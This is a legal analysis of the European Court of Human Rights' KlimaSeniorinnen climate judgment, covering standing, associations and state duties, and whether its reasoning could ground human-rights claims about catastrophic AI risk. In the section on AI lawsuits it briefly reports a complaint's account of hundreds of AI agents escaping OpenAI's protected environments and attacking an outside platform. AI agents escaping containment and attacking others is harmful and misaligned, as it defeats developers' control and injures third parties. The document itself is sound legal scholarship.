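# Climate exceptionalism in KlimaSeniorinnen and the analogy to AI risk

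## The judgment and the law it belongs to

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held for the first time that a state had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. The applicants were an association of older Swiss women and four of its members. The ruling binds Switzerland, but the Court framed the underlying duty as one that applies to all 46 European countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention").

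In reaching this result, the Court reasoned that climate change is too unlike a polluting factory for its earlier environmental rulings to fit, so it developed a separate approach. Commentators call this climate exceptionalism, a phrase the Court does not use. This matters outside climate law because advanced artificial intelligence may also endanger very large numbers of people at once, and someone who thinks a European government is neglecting that danger might want to apply the judgment's reasoning to AI.

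### The Court and the Convention

The Court sits in Strasbourg and belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. It has one judge for each member state. Its authority covers only the Convention. It cannot enforce the Paris Agreement or any other treaty, though it tries to interpret the Convention in harmony with them. Single judges and committees of three handle the hopeless and routine applications, and a Chamber of seven judges decides most of the harder ones. The Grand Chamber, with seventeen judges, takes the few cases that raise a serious question about what the Convention means. A case reaches it when a Chamber hands the case over before ruling or when a party wins a rehearing afterwards. Its judgments are final. The Chamber handed over the Swiss case in April 2022, and the Grand Chamber took it alongside two other climate applications, one against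 France and one against Portugal and 32 other states.

The case involves four articles of the Convention. Article 2 protects the right to life. Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Its text does not mention the environment, but the Court has long applied it to pollution severe enough to harm people's health or spoil their enjoyment of their homes. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing, which includes the right to have a court hear the claim. Article 34 sets out who may bring a complaint to the Court.

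Human rights limit what a state may do to people, but the Court also recognises positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right. Where an activity is hazardous, the state must have rules suited to that hazard, covering matters such as licensing, operation and supervision, and must apply them in practice. Through these obligations, the Convention also covers harm that private companies cause. A factory's neighbour cannot sue its owner in Strasbourg, but can complain there that the state failed to regulate the factory properly.

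The neighbour must have victim status, which ordinarily means that the state's act or omission affected him or her personally and directly. A person who only thinks a law is bad for the country has no case, because the Convention does not allow complaints brought in the general interest, known as *actio popularis*. The Court accepts claims about future harm only in highly exceptional circumstances, and the applicant needs reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation is likely to affect him or her personally. These rules make it difficult to complain of a danger to the whole population, because nothing sets the applicant apart from everybody else.

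Even when an applicant is well placed, the Court defers to governments on many questions. The margin of appreciation is the discretion it leaves to national authorities, who answer to voters and usually know local conditions better than the judges do. This margin is wide in environmental policy, though never unlimited. The living-instrument doctrine works in the other direction. It has the Court interpret the Convention in the light of present-day conditions rather than those of 1950, when governments signed it. The Court could not have reached its climate judgment without this doctrine, and the judges in the Swiss case disagreed mainly about how far it can go.

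Finally, applicants can go to Strasbourg only after exhausting national remedies, which means taking the complaint through their own country's courts. They must then apply within four months of the final decision (formerly six). On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states, partly because they had not first tried the Portuguese courts.

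### The women's case in Switzerland

The association had more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland. Their average age was 73, and close to 650 were 75 or older. Their age was the basis of the claim, because heatwaves kill older people disproportionately. The applicants submitted that older women accounted for nearly 90% of Switzerland's heat-related deaths in August 2018. The four individual applicants also submitted medical evidence. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She died before the Court gave judgment. Two others had cardiovascular or lung disease that hot weather made worse, and the fourth had asthma.

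In November 2016 the women wrote to the Swiss government and three federal bodies responsible for environment and energy, asking that Switzerland cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below it by 2030. They also listed specific steps, including a faster rise in the carbon dioxide tax on heating fuels and support for electric cars. Failing that, they asked for a formal ruling that the authorities' inaction was unlawful. The procedure they used lets people in Switzerland demand a decision about state conduct that affects their rights but was not issued as an official order.

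No Swiss authority or court ruled on the substance of the women's request. The federal environment department refused it in April 2017 because, it said, the women wanted general legislation to reduce emissions worldwide, which did not affect their individual legal positions. They appealed, and in November 2018 the Federal Administrative Court held that climate change would affect everyone in Switzerland and that women over 75 were not close enough to the matter, compared with the general public, to bring a claim. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed their last appeal in May 2020. It reasoned that the world would not pass the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" in the near future, so there was still some time to act, and that the alleged omissions did not yet affect the women's rights with sufficient intensity. In its view, the women should pursue their demands through politics. Both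 courts called the action an *actio popularis*, and neither decided whether the association, as distinct from the four individuals, had any right to be heard.

### What Strasbourg decided

The four individual applicants lost again, this time at the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that an individual qualifies as a victim in a climate case only if she has high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. It described this threshold as especially high. The judges accepted that the women belonged to a vulnerable group, but found that none had shown a critical medical condition that available public or personal precautions could not relieve. The court declared their complaints under Articles 2 and 8 inadmissible, along with those under Article 6.

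The association fared better, because the Court did not ask it to be a victim. An association may bring a climate case on behalf of affected people if it meets three conditions:

- it exists lawfully in the country concerned, or has standing to act there;
- its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people;
- it is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens.

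An organisation does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as victims themselves, so it could win a case that each of its members, suing alone, would lose. The Court chose this odd-looking result deliberately. It wanted judges to have some way to examine a failure of climate policy, but feared that a generous definition of "victim" would let almost anyone in Europe bring a case.

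The Grand Chamber then found a violation of Article 8 by 16 votes to 1. It held that the article entitles individuals to effective state protection when climate change seriously threatens their lives, health or quality of life. States have little discretion over whether to pursue that protection and what targets to set, but wide discretion over the means.

Switzerland still fell short. Its law required a 20% cut from the 1990 level by 2020, a target that the government itself had found insufficient for the long term in 2009. The country missed even that target. Emissions averaged about 11% below the 1990 level over 2013–2020, and were about 19% below it in 2020 alone, partly because of a mild winter and the pandemic. Voters rejected a replacement law in June 2021. Parliament passed a stopgap that ran to 2024, and then a Climate Act whose intermediate targets began only in 2031, so no Swiss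 law set a target for 2025 to 2030 when the judges adopted their ruling. Switzerland also hadn't worked out a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that can still be emitted for a given chance of staying below a given temperature rise. The judges doubted that any climate framework could be effective without some such figure. After making these findings under Article 8, they left open whether Article 2 applied to the association's complaint.

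The finding under Article 6 was unanimous and narrower. Most of the women's claim sought new legislation, and Article 6 gives no one the right to have a court order a parliament to legislate. But part of the claim concerned the authorities' failure to carry out reductions that Swiss law already required, and the Court held that the association should have had a hearing on that part. The Court was also unpersuaded by the Swiss judges' view that there was still time, which they had reached without properly examining the scientific evidence. Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, agreed with the Article 6 finding, but for more orthodox reasons.

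The Court left Switzerland largely free to decide what to do next. Its judgments are essentially declaratory, meaning that they establish a violation and the state chooses how to end it. The Council of Europe's governments supervise compliance through the Committee of Ministers. The Court sometimes indicates particular measures, but it ordered none here, saying that the issues were too complex for it to be detailed or prescriptive. The association had asked for no damages and received €80,000 for its costs.

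### Why people worried about AI might want a precedent

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen; through accident, such as a system acting in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop; or gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief has raised this concern.

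Few laws were written to address AI risk, so people who want a court to act on it rely on laws written for other purposes. In the most ambitious attempt so far, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want an order barring the companies from further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Other plaintiffs have made related demands. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want OpenAI barred from building self-improving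 models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal links these lawsuits to the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI on a large scale.

The nonprofits draw their account of the danger mostly from the defendants' own statements. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose lead plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and quotes the company's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites events that have already happened, such as the escape of hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI's protected environments in July 2026 and their attack on an outside platform. The complaint is advocacy, and some of its quotations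 are more than ten years old, but it shows what such plaintiffs think they can prove.

The California plaintiffs are suing companies and want a judge to order them to stop. A Convention claim could be brought only against a state, for failing to protect people within its jurisdiction, and the remedy would probably be a declaration. Because the United States is not a party to the Convention, an applicant would have to name a European government and say what it should have done about a technology that American and Chinese companies largely build. The advantage of relying on KlimaSeniorinnen is that, unlike unfair-competition law, it places a duty on governments to legislate in good time against a danger that is partly still to come, and allows an organisation to enforce that duty without first producing an individual victim.

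No application about catastrophic AI risk appears to have reached Strasbourg. One could be pending unnoticed, since the European Court of Human Rights (2026) counted 59,800 pending applications at the end of October and usually publishes nothing about a case before notifying the government concerned. The Court's known interest in AI is in other issues. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper that the Court's Registry (the judges' legal and administrative staff) prepared for a 2025 seminar, covers freedom of expression, fair trial and discrimination. In Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025), Arnfinn Bårdsen, one of the seventeen judges in KlimaSeniorinnen, wrote that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerns AI as such. He expects the case-law to grow step by step, after national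 rules are in place, with the living-instrument doctrine keeping the old rights effective.

A first applicant would therefore have no AI precedent to cite, but one very tempting climate precedent. The Court reasoned that climate change needed its own rules. Does that reasoning keep the judgment from serving as a model for claims about catastrophic AI risk, or does AI have features that could justify special rules too?

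## What the Court found different about climate change

In paragraphs 410 to 422 of its 657-paragraph judgment, the European Court of Human Rights gave its reasons for treating climate change separately. These paragraphs come before its rulings on victims, associations and targets, and the Court refers back to them repeatedly when it departs from its earlier case-law.

The Court began by saying that judges cannot replace elected bodies, whose job in a democracy is to pass the legislation that action on climate change mostly needs. But it added that democracy means more than the will of the majority, because governments must also respect the rule of law. It was widely agreed that states had so far done too little. Judges therefore had a reason to step in, but they risked ending up running general policy.

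### The ordinary environmental case

In paragraph 415, the Court described the environmental cases it was used to, in which harm comes from a specific source. In *Dzemyuk v. Ukraine*, for instance, the source was a cemetery close to the applicant's house. Judges in such cases know who lives near enough to be harmed, and they can generally determine whether the source caused the harm. They can also identify what the authorities did or failed to do about the source.

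The older legal tests depend on these facts and cannot be applied without a source. An applicant's distance from the source helps to show that she is a victim, and the state's duty is to regulate the source.

### Where climate change differs

Greenhouse gases come from many sources, and the harm from climate change depends on their total amount in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide, the main one, is not toxic at ordinary concentrations. It hurts people through a complex chain of effects, whichever country emitted it, whereas fumes from a smelter hurt the people who breathe them.

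The Court described how accumulated carbon dioxide warms the planet, which brings heatwaves, droughts, heavy rain and strong winds. These lead to wildfires, floods, landslides and avalanches. People are in immediate danger only at the later stages of this chain, and when and where that will happen is harder to predict than with a toxic pollutant. Whole populations are or will be exposed, though some people will suffer sooner and much more severely than others.

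The emissions also come from everyday activities in industry, energy, transport, housing, construction and agriculture. The Court observed that the sources are not limited to activities that could be labelled dangerous. Regulators therefore need rules for whole sectors of the economy, since inspecting particular installations cannot solve the problem. Local measures can help people adapt to a hotter climate, but adaptation alone will not be enough.

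A government also cannot deal with one sector and leave the rest. The Court called climate change "polycentric", a lawyers' word for a problem with so many connected parts that a decision about one affects all the others. Giving up fossil fuels takes coordinated policy and investment, public and private, and individuals will have to carry part of the burden. Governments must decide how to share that burden among people alive today, and between them and people not yet born.

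The Court devoted a separate paragraph to future generations, and of the differences it listed, this is the clearest argument for judges to do more. Future generations have no rights under the Convention, which protects only people who are alive. But they are likely to bear the worst consequences of present failures, and they have no part in present decisions. The Court saw a risk that short-term interests would therefore prevail in politics, and said this risk added to the justification for judicial review.

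The last item is almost an argument for courts to do less. Countries differ in their economies, geography and population, so the right policies differ too. Here the Court mentioned existential risk, but only in passing. It said that even if climate change threatens humankind's existence in the longer term, short-term action involves conflicts that democratic processes have to weigh, with judicial oversight. The size of the possible catastrophe is therefore not one of the Court's reasons for departing from the older case-law, although severity counts later, when the Court decides how much freedom to leave to governments.

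The Court concluded in paragraph 422 that, because of these "fundamental differences", it would be "neither adequate nor appropriate" to apply its existing environmental case-law directly to climate change. It would develop a "more appropriate and tailored approach", while "drawing some inspiration" from the older principles. Much of the disagreement about the judgment concerns how large a role the older case-law still has.

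### What the list leaves out

The Court did not cite scientific agreement about climate change, or the ability to calculate how much carbon dioxide the world may still emit, as a reason that climate change differs from a polluting factory, though readers may associate both with the judgment.

The Court considered scientific agreement afterwards, when it turned to proof. Applicants to the Court must in principle prove their facts beyond reasonable doubt, though it applies this standard flexibly, for example when only the government has the relevant information. Here it relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and whose findings no state in the case disputed. It then accepted as fact, among other things, that human activity is changing the climate, that this seriously threatens human rights, and that states know this and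 are able to act. Later still, it used the carbon budget as one way to measure a state's obligations.

The Court's reasons can be divided into two groups. The distinguishing features are the traits of climate change that made the older case-law a poor fit. Those features alone do not give judges a reason to make new rules. The supporting conditions, which allowed the Court to create a new duty, are uncontested science, goals that states had accepted by treaty, and a carbon budget. The Court uses neither term and does not group its reasons this way.

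The same features could also lead a court to stay out. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, an article on how far the Strasbourg case-law can go, identifies a sceptical position in judgments from the United Kingdom and the United States. On this view, climate policy raises polycentric social and economic questions that judges should leave to elected governments. The Swiss courts also turned the women away partly because climate change affects everyone. The Strasbourg judges explained that they could not do the same, citing the scientific evidence and the consensus in treaties that European states had joined voluntarily.

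A danger could therefore have all the features that set climate change apart but none of the conditions that helped the Court develop new rules. The old rules would fit it badly, but the Court would have little basis for new ones, so AI has to be examined for both the features and the conditions.

The groups overlap somewhat. Within the list itself, the Court supported its point about future generations by citing a promise that states had made in the UN's climate convention. Later it said that the tailored approach these differences required also needed to take account of the science on urgency and irreversible harm. When it explained why climate protection should weigh heavily against competing interests, it cited the scientific evidence alongside the cross-border effects of emissions and governments' poor record. Irreversibility is especially hard to place because it is a trait of the danger,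 but the Court relied on it mostly as a scientific finding.

### Causation and timing

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. An applicant in a climate case could hardly ever pass this test, because the heatwaves would come even if her own country had done everything it should. The Court accepted that the link between one state's failures and harm on its territory is "more tenuous and indirect" than with local pollution. But it reasoned that the state has a duty to reduce the risk, and that failing to do so makes the risk worse even when nobody can trace a particular illness to that failure. It therefore refused to apply a strict but-for test. Under such a test the association would almost certainly have lost, since Switzerland argued that its own emissions were too small a part of the problem.

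The Court also relaxed its requirements on timing. Article 2 applies to a person who has survived only if there was a "real and imminent" risk to her life. The Court said that in a climate case this can mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close to the applicant in place and time. It gave irreversibility as one reason for this reading. It went a little further under Article 6, saying that if harm is real and highly probable unless the authorities act, people should not be kept out of court solely because it is not strictly imminent. Merely speculative harm still does not count, so applicants must show that the harm is likely.

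### Individuals and associations

The Court's special treatment of climate change did not help individuals. Under the older case-law, a person could sometimes challenge a general measure because she belonged to a "class of people" whom it might directly affect. The Court refused to apply this rule to climate change, where the class "could cover virtually anybody". It reasoned that letting so many people use the courts to change general policy would undermine the separation of powers.

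The Court instead adopted the demanding test that the four women failed. Judges applying it consider factors such as how likely and distant the harm is, how long it would last, whether the risk is local or general, and how vulnerable the applicant is. The test does not apply to people who complain of a specific loss they have already suffered.

This test may not be new. Judge Eicke, who dissented, thought it hardly differed from the one in *Asselbourg v. Luxembourg*, a 1999 decision in which neighbours of a steelworks had to show more than "mere suspicions or conjectures" about future pollution. He also cited an older case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen applications for the Court, held that the applicants in that case were not victims, even though they had produced a series of scientific reports. *The Limits of Climate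 Change Litigation* likewise finds the test for individuals consistent with earlier environmental cases, which had long required harm that was severe, worse than the ordinary hazards of modern life, specific to the applicant and not too far in the future.

Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, reports in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that the Court has since found no individual standing under this test in cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway. He thinks future applicants will do better if they can also show that no workable adaptation measures exist for people in their position.

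The Court did the opposite for associations. It had previously been strict with them because an organisation has no health or home life that could be harmed. In *Asselbourg*, Greenpeace's Luxembourg branch could not claim to be a victim just because its registered office was near the steelworks. The main exceptions concerned people who could not act for themselves. In one, an organisation represented a Romanian man who had died without authorising anyone to bring his case.

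In the Swiss case the Court let an association sue on behalf of people who could have gone to court themselves. To decide whether an association meets the three conditions for suing this way, the Court considers factors such as its membership, its activities in the country, whether it is non-profit and how openly it operates. It also considers whether hearing the association would serve the proper administration of justice. The Court found that it would here, partly because the Swiss courts had not heard the individual women.

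The Court allowed the association, but not the four women, to bring the case, and justified this mainly by what is special about climate change. It called the problem "a common concern of humankind", and said that collective action may be one of the only ways to give a voice to people who are poorly represented in politics. So the threat climate change poses to everyone counted against the four women and in favour of their association. The Court also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to justice and that almost every member of the Council of Europe has ratified. The treaty does not cover climate litigation, and the Court did not copy its rules, which would have let in too many complaints, but it used them as a guide. An association concerned with another danger could make the same argument about collective harm, but it would need a substitute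 for Aarhus.

Eicke called the result "the worst of both worlds". He was willing in principle to relax the rules on standing if no individual could ever satisfy them, and he thought this was probably true of climate change. But the majority had rejected the four women's complaints for lack of evidence, which implied that a woman with better evidence might succeed. He thought this removed the justification for an exception and that the majority had created the very *actio popularis* it said it wanted to avoid.

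Pavli defends the two tests as complementary. He compares the association's claim to a class action, in which many people who have each suffered a little can challenge a serious overall harm, and says that business as usual does not work well in a "planetary crisis". He is defending his own court's case-law, but the comparison is fair. Legal systems allow collective claims for widely spread harm outside climate law, including in consumer and data protection. However, the comparison does not answer Eicke's objection about the text. Article 34 requires an organisation to claim to be a victim itself, and the Court had previously read it that way.

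*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* offers a way to narrow the gap between these positions. An association must represent people who face "specific threats or adverse effects", and the article suggests that the Court could develop this phrase into a weaker victim test, which the article calls "victim-status-lite". The Court has not said how demanding such a test would be.

### The new duty

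Once a case reaches the merits, the judgment favours applicants more clearly. In earlier environmental cases the Court had usually given states a wide margin of appreciation over their whole policy. In paragraph 543 it kept the margin wide for the choice of means but narrowed it for aims and targets. It did so because of the nature and gravity of the threat, the general consensus about what was at stake, and states' existing commitments to carbon neutrality. The last two are supporting conditions, so this part of the ruling would be hard to reproduce for a danger on which governments have agreed nothing.

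The split also affected how the Court treated Swiss democracy. Voters had rejected a new climate law in 2021, and the government said they had objected to the proposed means rather than the need for action. The Court replied that states have wide latitude over means, but that the vote had still left a gap in the law after 2020, and that Switzerland's constitutional arrangements did not change this. Eicke warned that the Court risked appearing to base a violation partly on the popular vote.

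The duty itself is more detailed than anything in the older case-law. Each state must take measures to reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching net neutrality within, in principle, the next three decades. To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court asks under paragraph 550 whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

- adopt general measures that set a timeline for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions still allowed until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
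- set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or in some other way, that can in principle meet the overall goal in time;
- provide evidence that they have met those targets or are in the process of doing so;
- keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
- act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent way, when they make and apply the rules.

The Court judges these points together, so a state that falls short on one is not necessarily in breach. States must also help people adapt to the most severe or imminent effects, publish the information their policy depends on, and have procedures for taking the public's views into account.

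Some of these requirements would make sense for almost any serious hazard. A government can update its rules as evidence comes in, act in good time and publish what it knows, whether the hazard is carbon dioxide or a chemical plant, and the older case-law already required much of this. The first two requirements are different because they presuppose an agreed goal and a measurable quantity. They also mattered most in the Swiss case, since Switzerland fell short on both.

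Under this duty, an applicant can complain that a government has no adequate plan, but she is much less likely to make it adopt the plan she prefers. Pavli reports that in a later case, *Fliegenschnee*, the Court found no Convention right to a specific measure such as a ban on selling fossil fuels.

### An awkward fit with dangerous activities

Two passages of the judgment are in tension. In paragraph 418, the Court distinguished climate change from earlier cases partly because its sources are not confined to activities that could be labelled dangerous. In paragraph 509, discussing the right to life, it said that complaints about climate policy best fit the category of cases about activities inherently capable of endangering someone's life. That category includes hazardous industry, but it would not ordinarily include driving to work or heating a flat.

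The passages can be reconciled because they answer different questions. Paragraph 418 concerns what the state has to regulate, where the problem is that emissions come from everywhere. In paragraph 509 the Court was deciding which threshold applies to people who are at risk but have not died, so it looked at the total effect of emissions. The evidence linking climate change to deaths, especially among vulnerable people, was strong enough to place the complaints in the life-threatening category.

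The Court does not give this explanation itself, and paragraph 509 did not decide the case. The Court later called it "questionable" whether the Swiss failings were life-threatening enough for Article 2 to apply, and it ruled under Article 8 alone. Still, paragraph 509 weakens any claim that the Court treated climate change as entirely separate from its other case law. The Court also began its account of the state's duty with the principles from its older cases on hazardous activities, before saying that it had to adapt them to climate change.

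### How much of the law is new

*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* finds the judgment strikingly innovative on causation and the standing of associations. On causation, it argues that the Court gave an old test a highly novel meaning. The test is whether measures that the state failed to take had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, but Swiss compliance alone could not materially improve the applicants' situation. The article considers the rest of the judgment consistent with earlier environmental law.

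The article describes the judgment as consistent because it respects four limits found in the older cases. Harm must be serious, specific and reasonably close in time before it engages Convention rights. The Court does not adopt a strong precautionary principle, which might, for example, require whoever creates a risk to prove that it is acceptable. A state is not to blame for missing a target if it took appropriate measures and the failure was not its own doing. Judges interpret substantive duties narrowly. According to the article, the Court can be expected to keep to these limits if it wants its case-law to remain coherent, although it can and sometimes does break with precedent.

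The first limit would exclude some of the gravest consequences of climate change. The article argues that, even for Europeans, the worst effects will probably come through mass migration from flooded or parched regions, followed by economic damage, political turmoil or war, and that such effects are too indirect, unspecific and remote to create Convention obligations. If so, the judgment is a better precedent for harms like heatstroke than for societal collapse, although the looser test for associations makes the boundary less certain.

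The article's case for continuity is weaker on the state's duty. In its older decisions the Court said it was not its job to determine exactly what the authorities should have done. It now expects a timeline, a quantified limit and intermediate targets. Pavli thinks the duty to bring net emissions to zero by about mid-century is closer to an obligation to achieve a result than to a duty to make proper efforts, and that the Court arguably went further here than other international courts. Eicke objected that the majority had created a new right and a new "primary duty" with no basis in the Convention, and had gone well beyond what the living-instrument doctrine permits.

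## The view that the doctrine is confined to climate change

A government defending itself against an AI claim would probably start with the wording of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment. The European Court of Human Rights repeatedly tied its new tests to "the climate-change context", and the detailed duty it laid down concerns only greenhouse gases. On this view, the judges knowingly made an exception for climate change alone.

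The wording alone would not settle the matter, because courts often decide only the case in front of them and extend the rule later. But the Court has since refused to extend its rule on associations to another widespread danger.

### The waste dumps of Campania

A seven-judge Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* in 2025, nine months after *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The case concerned waste, much of it hazardous, that criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned around Naples and Caserta for decades. The area became known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. The official zone covers 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people, just over half of Campania's population. The authorities had known about the dumping since the early 1990s at the latest. In 1997 a former insider told a parliamentary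 inquiry how extensive it was, but the state kept his evidence secret until 2013.

Five local associations applied to the Court alongside individual residents. The associations' founders, administrators and members all lived in the affected municipalities. The associations had campaigned against the dumping for years, lodged complaints and joined criminal proceedings as civil parties. The Chamber rejected their applications by six votes to one.

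Most of the Chamber's reasoning would have been the same before KlimaSeniorinnen. It praised associations as public watchdogs, but held that an association does not become a victim by relying on its members' rights. It also saw no reason for these associations to act on their members' behalf, because the members could have applied in their own names, as other residents had done, and nobody had argued that they were too vulnerable to do so.

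The Chamber then noted that the Grand Chamber had made its exception for associations because climate change is a common concern of humankind and its burdens should be shared between generations, and had limited the exception to "this specific context". The Italian case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change", and the Chamber found no other "special considerations" that justified an exception. So the Chamber relied on the special nature of climate change only to explain why no exception to the ordinary rules was available.

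The individuals did much better. The Chamber unanimously found a violation of Article 2, the right to life, which the Grand Chamber had left open in the Swiss case. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) identifies this as the first such finding about large-scale pollution. Italy had argued that no applicant could prove that the pollution had caused his or her illness. The Chamber replied that they did not have to, and reasoned as follows:

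- Unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste is inherently dangerous, which Italy hardly disputed.
- The authorities knew about the dumping, and from 1996 they also knew of rising cancer rates. Early studies had not shown a definite link between the two, but they raised credible concerns.
- The applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state itself listed as affected, where the pollution was continuous and unavoidable. That made the risk to their lives sufficiently real and imminent.
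- Scientific uncertainty about the effect on a particular person did not remove the duty to protect, because investigating the risk was an important part of that duty. Otherwise a state could escape its obligation by failing to investigate.

Italy had breached the duty because its response was late and fragmented. Its main programme for mapping contamination began only in 2013 and covered only agricultural land. The Chamber gave Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring body and a public information platform.

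The last step in this reasoning would appeal to anyone worried about a poorly understood technology, but only people with an address on the official list benefited from it. The Chamber rejected nine applicants because they, or the relatives they had lost, had not lived in a listed municipality, although the applicants pointed out that some of these homes were just across a road or bridge from one. In *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, Sefkow-Werner (2025) objects that the Chamber used the government's list to decide who counted as a victim while blaming the same government for failing to investigate where the pollution was. Bernasconi (2025) argues in *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato* that a later judgment has significantly limited what was new in the Article 2 ruling.

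The strongest argument that KlimaSeniorinnen cannot help applicants in an AI case combines the two rulings. None of the judges or commentators mentions AI, so this is an inference from their reasoning. An association could not get standing through the climate exception, because AI is not climate change, and an individual could not get it as the residents of Campania did, because nobody lives in an official zone of AI risk. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, for example, a person in Lisbon might be in as much danger as a person in Oslo.

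### Whether the two rulings fit together

Many commentators think the Court has contradicted itself. In *Victim or not*, written for ClientEarth, an environmental law group that intervened in both cases, Dabrowska finds that the Court reached opposite conclusions on standing. In *Not a Leg to Stand on*, Portela Giráldez blames "climate change exceptionalism" and complains that applicants cannot tell in advance whether an association or an individual should bring a case. He acknowledges the pragmatic defence that pollution harms people in identifiable places, while the effects of climate change are diffuse and global.

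Sefkow-Werner criticizes the Chamber for refusing to apply the Grand Chamber's climate rule in an environmental case, even though the Grand Chamber had drawn on the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, for that rule. She also observes that the Chamber judged Italy on the general risk to the population and the state's failure to act on it, without going into each applicant's illness. Associations tend to bring complaints about this kind of general risk and inaction.

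Judge Georgios Serghides, who dissented on this point, compared the waste with the Grand Chamber's description of climate change and found most of the same features. Pollutants build up in food and breast milk and may harm several generations. They cross borders in air and water. The problem is also polycentric, because reducing the pollutants takes coordinated policy across the economy and changes in how people consume. A lawyer arguing that the doctrine covers AI risk would probably make the same kind of comparison. That method persuaded only one judge out of seven here, which is discouraging for the AI argument because the danger from waste is far more like climate change than AI is.

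Judge Frédéric Krenc also thought the line between climate and environment was artificial and admitted to "a certain bewilderment", but he voted with the majority. He gave the most convincing explanation of how the rulings fit together, which is that the Grand Chamber relaxed its rules for associations because it had made its rules for individuals so strict. Without that change, there might have been a serious gap in protection. There was no such gap in the Italian case, since residents could apply without proving that pollution had made them ill.

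This explanation removes most of the contradiction, but it also weakens the climate-only view. If the exception exists to fill a gap in protection, it should be available wherever nobody can meet the victim test, which could well be the case for catastrophic AI risk.

Judge Pavli's defence of the climate rules has a similar effect, although he does not propose extending them. In Verfassungsblog, he accepts that judicial policy may influence who can sue, as long as some other route to a remedy stays open. He defends unusual rules for a "planetary crisis", but he justifies the rule on associations mainly on the ground that the harm is serious in total and spread over very many people. He thinks irreversibility and the effects on future generations support the rule but need not be the main reason for it. The Chamber in the Italian case had given the sharing of burdens between generations as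 one of its two reasons for confining the exception to climate change. Pavli's main reason applies to many other problems, as his comparison with class actions implies.

### How little the opening has given climate applicants

The Court has also applied its new rules sparingly in climate cases. According to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026), the Court decided five climate applications in 2025 and declared four inadmissible. The fifth, *Greenpeace Nordic*, concerned Norwegian oil and gas. In *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, Peters (2026) attributes the growing number of failed cases largely to the strict victim test.

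Two of the four were brought mainly against Italy. In *Uricchio v. Italy and 31 Other States*, the applicant submitted no medical documents, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In *De Conto*, the applicant submitted some, but the Court noted that they did not mention severe anxiety. Völkerrechtsblog questions whether a test designed around physical suffering can work for people whose complaint is climate anxiety. It is hard to say, for instance, what "reasonable measures to reduce harm" would mean for them.

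In *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by nine young people, born between 1997 and 2008, who argued that Germany's climate law did too little to protect them. They cited heatwaves, air pollution, contaminated water in Lake Constance and flooding in Hamburg. The Court found that they had shown no specific vulnerability and called their submissions "of a generalised nature". Most people's fears about AI would be at least as general. A committee of three judges decided the question of vulnerability in twelve paragraphs, which suggests that the Court regards the point as settled.

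The Austrian case, *Fliegenschnee*, is more relevant to AI because an association took part. The applicants wanted a ban on selling fossil fuels. They included an elderly man who said he had heart disease and had suffered a heart attack, and a farmer who had lost crops to drought. The European Court of Human Rights' summary, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025), states that none of the three individuals had provided evidence of being personally affected.

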